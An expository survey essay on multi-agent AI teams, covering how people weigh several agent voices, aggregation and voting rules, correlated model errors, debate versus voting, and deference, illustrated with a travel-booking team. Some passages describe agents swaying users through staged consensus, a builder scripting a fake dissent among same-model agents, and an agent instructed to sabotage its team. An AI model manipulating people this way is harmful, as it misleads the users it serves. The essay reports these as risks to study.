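The teams did better than either the humans or the agents would have done alone. They rarely passed up a correct suggestion (3.9%) or dropped a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7%). But when one agent repeated the humans' wrong answer, the teams failed to take up the correct answer 64.5% of the time. They seem to have treated the agreeing agent as confirmation and discounted the other agent. When humans and agents disagreed, using the confidence scores to pick an answer worked about as well as chance,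 but explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped people abandon wrong answers.

Separate voices also let people silence an agent. In another part of the game, agents could answer without asking their teammates, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. After one agent interrupted a question about Christ with the answer "Willy Wonka", its teammates immediately asked to mute it. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, even though teams usually did it too late. Muted agents still offered suggestions on questions where humans had the final say, so a team could keep using an agent's knowledge without trusting its judgment about when to speak. A traveller can't silence one agent if a spokesperson blends all the findings into one message, because the message doesn't show which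 agent to ignore.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) comes closest to testing one voice that names its sources. Participants received an AI system's overall recommendation, either alone or with explanations, separate advice for each type of input, or both. They relied on the system appropriately, following good advice and overriding bad advice, 61.8% of the time with the recommendation alone, 63.1% with the separate advice, 63.9% with explanations and 66.9% with both.

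However, people only followed the advice more often; they didn't get better at telling good advice from bad. This improved their decisions because they had been too quick to reject advice. Across the experiment, they overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in only 9.7%. With a less reliable system, the same extra detail could make decisions worse. If the coordinator names the agent behind each finding, the traveller may just become more willing to accept whatever it recommends.

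### Sharing a room with several agents

Letting every agent speak is harder when the conversation never ends. In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) considers shared workrooms for nuclear power plants, where human operators and several language-model agents exchange messages while the plant keeps running. None of the agents controls the plant. One watches the alarms, another looks up procedures, and another challenges weak claims.

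Hildebrandt accepts that a single agent is easier to supervise, and recommends several only where the work can be divided, for example into separate streams of information. In an open chat, several agents may answer the same question at once, or keep replying to one another until the important message is hard to find. An agent may also finish a well-reasoned answer after the plant's state has changed. If an agent has timed out, the others may mistake its silence for agreement.

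Hildebrandt proposes that operators address questions to particular agents, and that an agent with nothing to add send a short "pass" message giving the reason. With this rule, the coordinator in the booking team couldn't count a reviewing agent's silence as approval. Operators could also pause the room and ask what has changed since they left, where the agents disagree and which claims are based on current data. Hildebrandt hasn't tested these design arguments on operators, but sensibly suggests testing whether an operator who comes back after an absence can quickly work out the state of the plant and what is still unresolved.

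Software can also control who speaks. *A Multimodal Framework for Human-Multi-Agent Interaction* (Hasan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a central coordinator scores how appropriate it would be for each of two humanoid robots to reply. Robots that score above a threshold speak one after the other. In a demonstration, a person asked for help choosing between two bottles. One robot mentioned that its vision was limited and gave general advice, while the other made a personal suggestion. A single combined answer could easily have left out the first robot's limitation. Hasan and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find the arrangement helpful.

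### Persuasion by agreement

Several agents can also persuade people just by agreeing with one another. In Lee and Lee's *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 people each joined a group chat with three agents, all running GPT-4o. Over four rounds of chat, participants repeatedly rated their opinion on an issue and their confidence in it. The researchers decided in advance which side each agent would take. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two supported the participant and one dissented. The last version began with the same split, but the two supporters switched to the dissenter's side one at a time.

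On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence also rose quickly. They changed their opinions least when only one agent disagreed. When agents that had supported them gradually switched sides, people's confidence rose later but ended up higher than with a lone dissenter. The effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value.

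Lee and Lee conclude that agreement among agents influences people independently of what the agents say. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because three opposing agents also present more opposing arguments than one, and some participants may have been responding to the arguments. But when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held on to their original view more firmly.

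An agent can influence people without addressing them, by reacting to a third party. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants and an AI agent listened to the same persuasive case about eating habits. Participants became more receptive once the agent was persuaded. If it was never persuaded, their attitudes changed less than those of people who listened without such an agent. A hotel chain could exploit this by having one agent play a doubtful customer and another persuade it while a traveller watches.

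Agents can pull a group towards their own way of speaking even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, members worked in random pairs, and each saw the other's description and how similar it was to their own. All the agents in the main experiment ran on the same Qwen model, and before anyone had interacted, their descriptions were already much more alike than people's.

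Three agents in a group of 24 made the group's final descriptions about 8% more similar than those of an all-human group. With eight or twelve agents, the descriptions were less similar than in the all-human group. With eighteen agents, they were similar again, but the people's descriptions had moved towards the agents'. Groups with few agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with mostly agents settled on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

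People were reluctant to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI, except in groups made up mostly of agents. But people in those groups agreed less with the final description. This suggests that people may go along with a group of agents without being convinced, though the evidence is tentative because each such group had only six human members.

### Several names, one model

Suppose the booking team's builder names the three reviewing agents Maya, Tom and Priya and lets each write to the traveller. All three recommend the same hotel, but they run on the same model with the same instructions and have read the same web page. The traveller seems likely to mistake their messages for three independent checks. Bejarano and colleagues' viewers inferred separate minds from separate names and voices, and Lee and Lee's participants shifted their opinions when all the agents were on one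 side. But neither experiment compared people who knew that one model was behind all the voices with people who didn't, so it is unclear how much knowing this would help.

Human experts share teachers and textbooks too, and nobody calls a panel of doctors from the same medical school a fraud. But a patient can ask where the doctors trained, and a hospital can't produce ten more of them for almost nothing, whereas a builder can add more names if three don't persuade the traveller.

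Sharing a model is only part of the problem, because agreement is good evidence only if the agents could have been wrong independently. Three agents on one model that have separately checked the airport map, the timetable and the record of past delays may give the traveller better evidence than three different models that have all read the same outdated page. In the worst case, one model writes all three parts in a single reply, with no separate checks. The traveller could see the same three names in each case.

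Labelling an agent with what it checked, such as "airport map", would therefore be more useful than giving it a first name. Lee and Lee similarly propose that interfaces show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and when they reuse the same evidence. If the only label were "same model", the traveller might dismiss an objection from the one agent that had looked at the map.

Disagreement doesn't prove independence either. Some of Lee and Lee's participants saw the lone dissenter as more independent than its "yes-men" colleagues, although the researchers had assigned its position too. A dishonest builder could have Priya raise a small objection and then withdraw it, which might be more convincing than having all three agree from the start.

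People can partly judge from experience whether agents are independent. The agents in the trivia tournaments had nicknames such as RodeRunner and Magicarp, and the players didn't know which models were behind them. But over many questions, a player could notice that two agents kept making the same mistakes. A traveller who books one trip doesn't see enough of the agents' work to notice such a pattern.

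A builder can also show people several answers and tell them that all of them come from one model. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) describes an interface that shows ten responses from a single model to the same question and can highlight their similarities. If all ten responses said that the connection was long enough, the traveller would learn that the model answers consistently, but not whether it had looked up the walking time between the gates.

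## Settling disagreement before the group answers

Agents that write to the traveller separately can leave their disagreements for the traveller to sort out. A team that sends a single answer, or has to decide whether to buy a ticket, needs to settle them first. The right way to settle a disagreement depends on what it is about.

Suppose the plan includes a forty-minute connection, and two reviewing agents disagree about whether the traveller will reach the second gate in time. This is a disagreement about facts, and the airport map may show which agent is wrong. If both expect the traveller to make it by running, but one thinks the traveller would pay more to avoid the run, they disagree about what the traveller wants. If the traveller can answer, asking is a better way to settle that than a vote among the agents. The agents may also agree about the risk and the traveller's preferences but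 disagree about what to do, such as whether to book now or ask first.

A vote on what to do can hide the other two kinds of disagreement. One agent may reject a flight because the connection is too short, and another because it is too long. Both are counted as votes against the flight, so the tally doesn't show that their reasons contradict each other.

Asking doesn't settle everything when a trip has several principals. Suppose two friends rate one hotel 10 and 3, and another 6 and 6. Adding up the ratings favours the first hotel, while a rule that protects the less satisfied friend favours the second. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested which rule a language model applies when nobody has said who should choose it. In one experiment, 95.5% of GPT's choices, 59.2% of Qwen's and 43.9% of Claude's fit a rule labelled ADD, which in this field usually means adding up ratings.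 But in another preference setting, GPT's share was 55.6%. The models still differed when users explicitly let them choose the rule, so the hotel that two friends get may depend on which model they use.

### Rules for combining judgments

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several agents' judgments into one group judgment. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) treats it as a function that takes a list of individual judgments, ⟨J₁, …, Jₙ⟩, and returns a collective judgment, J. The simplest rule for choosing between two options is a majority vote. When there are more than two, the option with the most votes may have less than half of them, a plurality rather than a majority.

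Equal votes waste information if some agents are much more reliable than others. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, so the team would do better to listen to its best member. For independent agents and two equally likely options, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability p is

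w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

This gives the strong agent a weight of 2.20 and each weak agent 0.41, so the weak agents together can't outvote it. A builder rarely knows these probabilities. According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which agents discuss a question, designers typically base the weights on an agent's confidence or on how consistent its answers are across rounds. Both are poor substitutes for the probabilities if an agent can be confidently and consistently wrong.

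When agents disagree about a quantity, the team can take the average or the median. If they estimate the walk between gates at 12, 14 and 40 minutes, the average is 22 and the median is 14. Dietrich and List point out that a few wild estimates can't shift the median much, and that it is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. In Francis Galton's 1907 report, about 800 people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the median guess was 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. But ignoring the 40-minute estimate is a mistake if it came from the only agent that checked the map.

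Agents can also rank the options. Rankings contain more information than single votes, but the majority preferences between pairs of options can form a cycle. Suppose one agent ranks three flights morning, afternoon, evening, another ranks them afternoon, evening, morning, and a third ranks them evening, morning, afternoon. Two of the three prefer morning to afternoon, two prefer afternoon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning, so the team needs a further rule to choose a flight.

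In discussion to consensus, the agents revise a shared answer until enough of them accept it. The threshold may be more than half, more than two thirds or all of them. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* reports that in 20.6% of systems the agents talk until they are unanimous.

Finally, a judge agent can read the others' arguments and decide, as in 13.4% of the systems in the survey. A judge always produces an answer, and can favour one well-supported objection over two approvals given without reasons. But it may miss the same errors as the other agents. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models to grade other models' answers to exam questions. Each judge gave less accurate models higher marks than they deserved, especially models from its own company or family, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

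### The jury calculation

The standard argument for letting agents vote on facts is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right with probability 0.7. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If five agents are each right with probability 0.7, independently of one another, their majority vote is right with probability 0.837. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this probability keeps rising towards 1 as the group grows, as long as every voter is independent and more likely to be right than wrong. If each agent is right with probability 0.4, the majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and adding more agents lowers that probability further.

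If the three agents always make the same errors, the majority is right with probability 0.7, the same as a single agent. If exactly two agents are wrong whenever any agent is wrong, the majority is right with probability 0.55, which is worse than a single agent.

Keeping the agents apart doesn't make them independent in the sense the calculation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate still tend to make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence or think about it in the same way.

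Misleading questions also limit how much voting helps. Suppose three quarters of the questions are straightforward, and an agent gets these right with probability 0.85. The rest are misleading, and it gets them right with probability 0.25. Its overall accuracy is still 0.7, but a majority vote among three agents now reaches only about 0.744. Seven agents reach only about 0.759, and larger groups fall back towards 0.75, because a very large group is almost always right on the straightforward questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

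Language models' errors seem to be far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. A builder who upgrades every agent to a better model may therefore get better individual answers but benefit less from having the agents vote.

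A majority vote of 15 models scored lower than the best single model in Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The vote scored 0.843 and the best model 0.905, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

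Shared errors must explain much of this result. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and a majority of 15 such models with independent errors would be right about 98% of the time. An equal vote can also fall short of the best member without any shared errors, as it does for the agents with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. The vote of the 15 models did beat the average model, so it could still help a builder who doesn't know which model is best.

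A standard formula converts correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the simulated prediction markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of one model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time and one agent alone was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

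Buying models from several companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the agreement may come from questions whose answers were already in the models' training data.

### When each condition passes but the booking fails

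Majorities have another problem besides shared errors. Suppose an employer pays for the trip, and the team should book only if the fare is within budget and company policy allows the trip. Each of the three reviewing agents judges both conditions and draws the correct conclusion from its own judgments.

| | Fare within budget? | Policy allows the trip? | Book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
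| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the coordinator reported every majority, it would tell the traveller that the fare is within budget, that policy allows the trip, and that the team shouldn't book. The group would contradict itself even though each agent is consistent. Legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described this problem in courts, where one majority of judges may find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant broke it, yet most vote that the defendant isn't liable. Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma.

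In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule doesn't solve the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more that judges at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. They ask for a rule that meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
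- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They also require the group's judgments to be rational. The group must accept each proposition or its negation (completeness), must not accept both (consistency), and must accept whatever follows from what it has accepted (deductive closure). The theorem is that no rule can meet all of these requirements.

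The booking team example shows why. Let P be "the fare is within budget" and Q be "policy allows the trip". Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many agents support it. P has two supporters, Q has two, "P and Q" has one, and "not both P and Q" has two.

1. Suppose two supporters are enough for the group to accept a proposition. The group then accepts P, Q and "not both P and Q", which is a contradiction.
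2. Suppose two supporters aren't enough. The group then doesn't accept "not both P and Q", so by completeness it must accept "P and Q". P follows from that, so the group must accept P as well. But P has only two supporters, which by assumption isn't enough.

The problem also extends from yes-or-no questions to numerical estimates. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Averaging the estimates causes a similar problem.

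A team therefore has to give something up. If it votes only on the conditions and derives the decision from them, it books the flight and can explain why, but it gives up systematicity because the agents' own views on booking no longer count. It may even book a flight that all three reviewers reject. With a third condition, that the connection is long enough, this happens if each reviewer thinks a different condition fails, because every condition still passes by two votes to one.

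If the team votes only on the conclusion, it doesn't book, which is what most of the agents recommend. But it then has no judgment on the conditions, so it gives up completeness. If the traveller asks which condition failed, the coordinator can only say that the reviewers disagree.

Voting on the conclusion is also more cautious. Suppose each of three independent agents judges each of the two conditions correctly with probability 0.7. When both conditions hold, the team books 61.5% of the time if it votes on the conditions and 48.5% if it votes on the conclusion. When exactly one condition fails, it wrongly books 16.9% of the time with the first method and 11.4% with the second. For a non-refundable ticket, the lower rate of wrong bookings may be worth the missed opportunities.

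List and Pettit also discuss letting one member decide, perhaps only when a contradiction arises, but this gives up anonymity. Another option is to accept only what a large enough majority supports. With three propositions, a threshold above two thirds rules out contradictions. Three agents would then have to be unanimous, so the team in the table would reach no judgment at all. List and Pettit worry that such a group would get little done. This is less of a problem for a booking team, because it can ask the traveller or the employer.

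Dropping the demand for anonymity doesn't help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Franz Dietrich and List later showed that, for a case like this one, any rule that always gives complete and consistent results, treats each proposition separately and respects unanimous judgments must copy one fixed member.

The budget and the policy are both written down, so an agent that quotes the relevant line may end the disagreement before anyone votes. A builder could also have one agent check the fare and another check the policy. This prevents the dilemma, but then no other agent is there to catch either one's mistakes.

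### Does talking help?

Agents can discuss a question before they vote, and many builders expect this to improve the answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared ways of ending such a discussion. Three agents with different expert personas, running on the small Llama 3 8B model, discussed questions from six tests. In some groups, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted. They voted by casting one vote each, ranking the answers, approving any number of answers, or dividing 25 points among them. In other groups, discussion ended once enough agents agreed: more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them.

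The table gives average scores in percent. The single agent reasoned step by step before answering, and the voting average leaves out approval voting.

| Test | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist questions that are hard to look up) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
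| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge questions and voting works better for reasoning. Voting's advantage in reasoning comes almost entirely from two tests, since voting and consensus tied on StrategyQA. On reading comprehension, consensus did worse than a single agent overall. It did better than voting on questions the text doesn't answer, perhaps because a team that needs every member's agreement is less likely to make up an answer.

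Besides using different decision rules, voting groups had to talk for three rounds and kept several candidate answers, while consensus groups stopped after 1.42 rounds on average. Extra rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, and having every agent draft an answer before seeing the others' answers improved results by up to 3.3%. So voting may work partly because it keeps several answers under consideration. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved every option, much as the AI Village's agents did when they elected a leader.

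The thesis behind this work, Kaesberg's *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), also tested a judge agent. Like voting, the judge worked better on logic tasks than on knowledge tasks. A single agent that challenged the group's final answer could detect mistakes but couldn't directly improve the answer.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether agents answer more accurately if they debate before voting. They gave five agents running on the same small model questions from seven tests, and compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. With a Qwen model, a single agent averaged 72.1%, an immediate vote 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. With a Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Longer debates generally did worse. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents scored 99% by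 voting immediately. When every agent read all the others' answers, the score fell to 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after three.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent holds a belief about every possible answer and strengthens its belief in an answer each time another agent gives it. It works like an urn with 7 white balls for the right answer and 3 black balls for a wrong one. Draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. The expected share of white balls is now

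0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

The share in any particular urn goes up or down, but the average stays where it was. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the model, if p is an agent's belief in the right answer,

E[ pₜ | beliefs at round t − 1 ] = pₜ₋₁

Debate alone doesn't raise the agents' expected belief in the right answer, and it can make a majority vote less accurate by making the agents more alike. If three agents are each right with probability 0.7 and their errors are independent, their majority answer is right with probability 0.784. If they first talk until they all give the same answer, and the talk hasn't improved their average accuracy, that probability falls to 0.7.

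The theorem assumes that the other agents' average belief in the right answer equals the agent's own, and that agents respond to answers without regard to the arguments behind them. Supporters of debate would say that the second assumption leaves out the reason to debate. If the third reviewing agent writes that the gates are 25 minutes apart and links to the map, its message should count for more than an unsupported approval.

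If right answers come with better evidence, so that drawing a white ball from the urn adds two white balls, the expected share of white balls rises to about 0.716. If wrong answers are more persuasive, so that drawing a black ball adds two black balls, the share falls to about 0.684. Whether debate helps then depends on whether agents find right answers more convincing than wrong ones. An agent may also give in to social pressure, regardless of the evidence.

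Choi and colleagues tested changes meant to steer debate towards correct answers. Debate easily beat voting in an impractical version that locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. More realistic versions encouraged agents to keep or adopt the previous round's majority answer. With the Qwen model, these raised debate's accuracy to about 76.3%, still slightly below that of an immediate vote. In one test of medical questions, agents with different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, scored 84.2% after debate and 82.4% by voting.

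Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* uses the same framework to study confidence and diversity, which are plausible ways to break the urn's symmetry. In *Hear Both Sides*, each agent sees the previous majority answer along with the other agents' messages, to prompt it to check that answer and concentrate on the disputed points. This is sensible, but showing agents the majority answer could also make them follow it.

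The better reason for discussion is that agents often have different information, a situation Choi and colleagues' main experiments don't test. The reviewing agent with the map can't pass on the walking time by voting. But *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that such facts can get lost in discussion. In cases that a model judged correctly when it had all the facts, groups of agents reached a wrong final judgment 19.2% of the time after important facts dropped out of the discussion. Groups also drifted towards the view that the underlying model favoured from the start, even when the agents began with different evidence and positions. A builder can reduce the loss by keeping a shared list of facts and sources outside the conversation and having the agents reread it before they decide.

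Agreement at the end of a discussion is also weak evidence that the answer is right. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) simulated 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle, replacing each person with an agent that started from that person's answer. The agents reached full agreement much more often than the people had. After correcting for differences in how people and agents took part, the gap was about 34 percentage points for agents in chat mode and 44 for agents in reasoning mode. The simulated groups' agreement didn't track their accuracy.

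For questions of fact, it seems best to collect and record the agents' answers before they talk, and to let them discuss only where they differ and have something new to share. Most of these experiments used small models and questions with known answers, so voting and debate could compare differently for stronger agents that look things up.

### What to tell the traveller

Once the team has settled on an answer, the coordinator can report the verdict alone, the split, or the reasons for the dissent.

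The verdict alone is quick to read, and it is enough for most decisions. A traveller who hands over a booking doesn't want to hear that the agents disagreed about seat 14A or 15A. But the verdict doesn't show how strong the evidence is, because "We recommend this flight" could follow either a unanimous vote or a split one. Suppose three independent agents, each with an accuracy of 0.7, choose between two options that were equally likely to be right beforehand. If all three agree, their answer is right with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. If they split two to one, the majority's answer is right with probability 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063), or 70%. In the split vote, one approval and the objection cancel out, so the traveller has the same evidence as a single agent's answer would give.

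Reporting the split fixes this and takes only a few more words, but the numbers are easy to misread. Three agents that make the same errors can be unanimous and still be no more reliable than one. If the agents talked before voting, the final count may also overstate their agreement, so the coordinator should report the count from before the discussion, or both counts. The split also gives the traveller nothing to act on, because learning that one agent out of three objects may worry them but doesn't tell them what to check.

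When the coordinator gives reasons, the person can check them. If it writes, "One reviewer puts the walk between gates at 25 minutes, and the other two didn't look it up," the traveller can see that the two approvals aren't evidence against the objection. The traveller may also know something the agents don't, such as needing a stick to walk. But reasons take longer to read, and the coordinator chooses which ones to pass on and how to word them.

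Evidence on how disclosure changes decisions is limited. The experiments on how people respond to several voices suggest that dissent and specific reasons can help, but that extra detail may just make people follow advice more often.

In *ARGSBASE*, Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026) built an interface that gives people much fuller information. A user discusses a topic with two agents and a moderator while another agent maintains a side panel with a summary, the points of agreement, the open questions and a map of the arguments. All 12 people who tried it said that it helped them consider several perspectives and that the open questions encouraged them to reflect. One found the argument map harder to understand than the rest of the panel. Turkstra and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. Also, people who agree to test a discussion tool are probably more patient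 than a traveller buying a ticket.

How much the agents tell the traveller can reasonably depend on the kind of disagreement. If they disagreed about a fact and then found the answer in a document, they only need to give the answer. If they are still unsure and a mistake would be expensive, they should explain why they are unsure. If they disagree about what the traveller wants, they should ask rather than decide for them, for example, "Would you pay $90 more to avoid a tight connection?"

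The team that split over the budget and the company policy should give its reasons too, because its verdict makes little sense without them. The coordinator could write, "We haven't booked yet. One reviewer thinks the baggage fee puts the fare over budget, and another thinks your company's policy rules out this trip. Are you checking a bag, and has your manager approved the trip?"

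## When one agent should defer to another

The two reviewing agents that approved the short connection defer to the third, which checked the airport map, if they adopt its judgment in place of their own.

An agent that changes its verdict only because the coordinator orders it to is obeying rather than deferring, because its judgment hasn't changed. An agent that had already worked out that the connection is too short agrees with the third agent without deferring to it. Trust is the expectation that another agent will get things right, and an agent can trust a colleague and still check the map. If the third agent sends the others the map and they read it, they learn about the connection from the map, and it hardly matters who sent it.

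In most of these cases the coordinator receives three objections. But an objection from an agent that deferred adds no further judgment, and one from an agent that obeyed gives the coordinator no information about what that agent found.

### Grounds for deferring

An agent can have reason to defer to another because the other is better at the kind of question at hand or has better evidence. The third reviewing agent, for example, may run on the same model as the other reviewers and be no more capable, but it has read the map. The others therefore have a reason to defer to it on the walking time, but not on whether the traveller would pay more for a direct flight.

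When the principal assigns a decision to one agent, the others should act on its choice, but the role alone gives them little reason to think the choice is a good one. If a traveller wants the flight agent to choose the airline, the other agents should go along with its choice, though they can still report that they would have chosen differently. The role is a stronger reason to defer when there is no factual question to settle and somebody just has to decide, as with two equally good hotels.

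Even when one agent is clearly the best, the others shouldn't always defer to it. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently. The best is right with probability 0.75 and the other two with probability 0.7. A majority vote is right if the best agent and at least one other are right, or if the best is wrong and both others are right:

P = 0.75 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.25 × 0.7² = 0.6825 + 0.1225 = 0.805

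If the other two defer to the best agent, the team is right with probability 0.75, more than five percentage points lower than if they vote. If the best agent is right with probability 0.9, the vote gives about 0.868, so deferring is better. The two methods are equally accurate when that probability is about 0.845.

The team also has to know which agent is best. If it picks the 0.9 agent only 80% of the time and otherwise defers to a 0.7 agent, it is right with probability 0.86, slightly less than with a vote. Deference works better when the weaker agents share errors. If the two weaker agents always make the same mistakes, they outvote the best agent whenever they disagree with it, so the majority is right with probability 0.7. Deferring to a 0.75 agent would then be better than voting.

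Groups of language models can defer too little. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss a problem for four rounds. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness after a yacht fire, and only one agent had the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The teams did worse than that agent alone, even when their instructions named it as the expert and pressed the others to defer. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. On five sets of test questions, teams of stronger models scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member.

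The agents that Pappu and colleagues tested tended to compromise. If the agent with the map puts the walk at 25 minutes and the other two guess 10, an average of 15 makes a risky connection look safe. But compromising also limited the damage when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team. Agents that readily follow a declared expert would presumably also follow an impostor.

### Handing over a vote

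Deference can be built into a voting rule. In liquid democracy, each voter either votes or hands their vote to another voter, who can then cast all the votes they hold or pass them on.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, in *Liquid Democracy*, asked when this leads to better decisions than direct voting. In their model, one of two options is correct, and voters can hand their vote only to someone who is more likely to be right by at least a fixed margin. This favours delegation, because nobody ever picks a worse delegate. They then set two modest requirements:

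- Positive gain: for every large enough number of voters, there is some group in which delegation raises the probability of a correct decision by at least a fixed amount.
- Do no harm: as groups grow, any loss compared with direct voting shrinks towards zero.

Kahng and colleagues proved that no local rule can meet both. A rule is local if each voter decides by considering only the voters they know and which of those are better informed.

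In their simplest example of what goes wrong, everyone knows one central voter, who is right with probability 4/5, while all the others are right with probability 2/3. Each of the others makes their own vote more accurate by delegating it to the central voter. But if they all do so, the group is right 80% of the time, however large it is. If everyone votes directly, a group of three is also right 80% of the time, but a group of five is right 83% of the time and a group of 101 more than 99.9%.

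The general proof extends this idea to any local rule with positive gain, since such a rule must have voters delegate in some surroundings. Kahng and colleagues construct a large group where many voters are in such surroundings and their votes end up with a few people. When those few are wrong, the group is wrong, although direct voting would almost certainly have been right. The voters can't prevent this because none of them knows how many others have delegated to the same person.

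Later findings on liquid democracy are mixed. According to *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021), Caragiannis and Micha found cases in which local delegation does much worse than either direct voting or letting one voter decide everything. But *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that Berinsky and colleagues found liquid democracy meets probabilistic versions of both requirements under more realistic assumptions about how people delegate. In two experiments by Campbell and colleagues, participants delegated two to three times as often as the theory predicted. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) reports that majority voting gave the best decisions in both experiments and that liquid democracy did much worse.

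Kahng and colleagues propose a central rule that caps the number of votes anyone can receive. They mention a linguistics professor in the German Pirate Party who, according to *Der Spiegel*, gathered so many votes that his "vote was like a decree." A cap should be easier to enforce in a team of agents, because ordinary software can track every delegation. The cap makes little difference with three reviewing agents, but it could matter a great deal if a hundred agents defer to the same one.

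A cap doesn't help if the delegates all fail together. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) proved that delegating to whoever is better on average can do harm when voters delegate before some public information arrives that affects everyone's accuracy. Suppose many agents are right 60% of the time whatever happens. Many others rely on a published airport map, and are right 95% of the time if it is current and 45% if it is outdated. If both cases are equally likely, the map readers average 70%. But if each of the 60% agents delegates to a different map reader, a large group will almost always be right when the map is current and usually wrong when it isn't. A large group of the 60% agents voting directly would almost always be right in both cases. The safest of Gilbert and colleagues' rules lets a voter delegate only to someone who is better in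 both cases.

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes what may be the first use of vote delegation to combine several answers from a language model. The method treats groups of similar answers as voters, and each group delegates more of its vote to groups whose text resembles its own. Similarity is easy to measure, but it is a doubtful reason to defer because answers can resemble one another by sharing the same mistake.

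### Why a subordinate agent may keep quiet

An authority gradient is a gap in rank, skill or experience large enough to disrupt communication. The term comes from aviation, and researchers have since used it to explain errors in medicine. A captain may give a vague order, assuming the copilot knows the rest, and a copilot who notices a mistake may be afraid to mention it.

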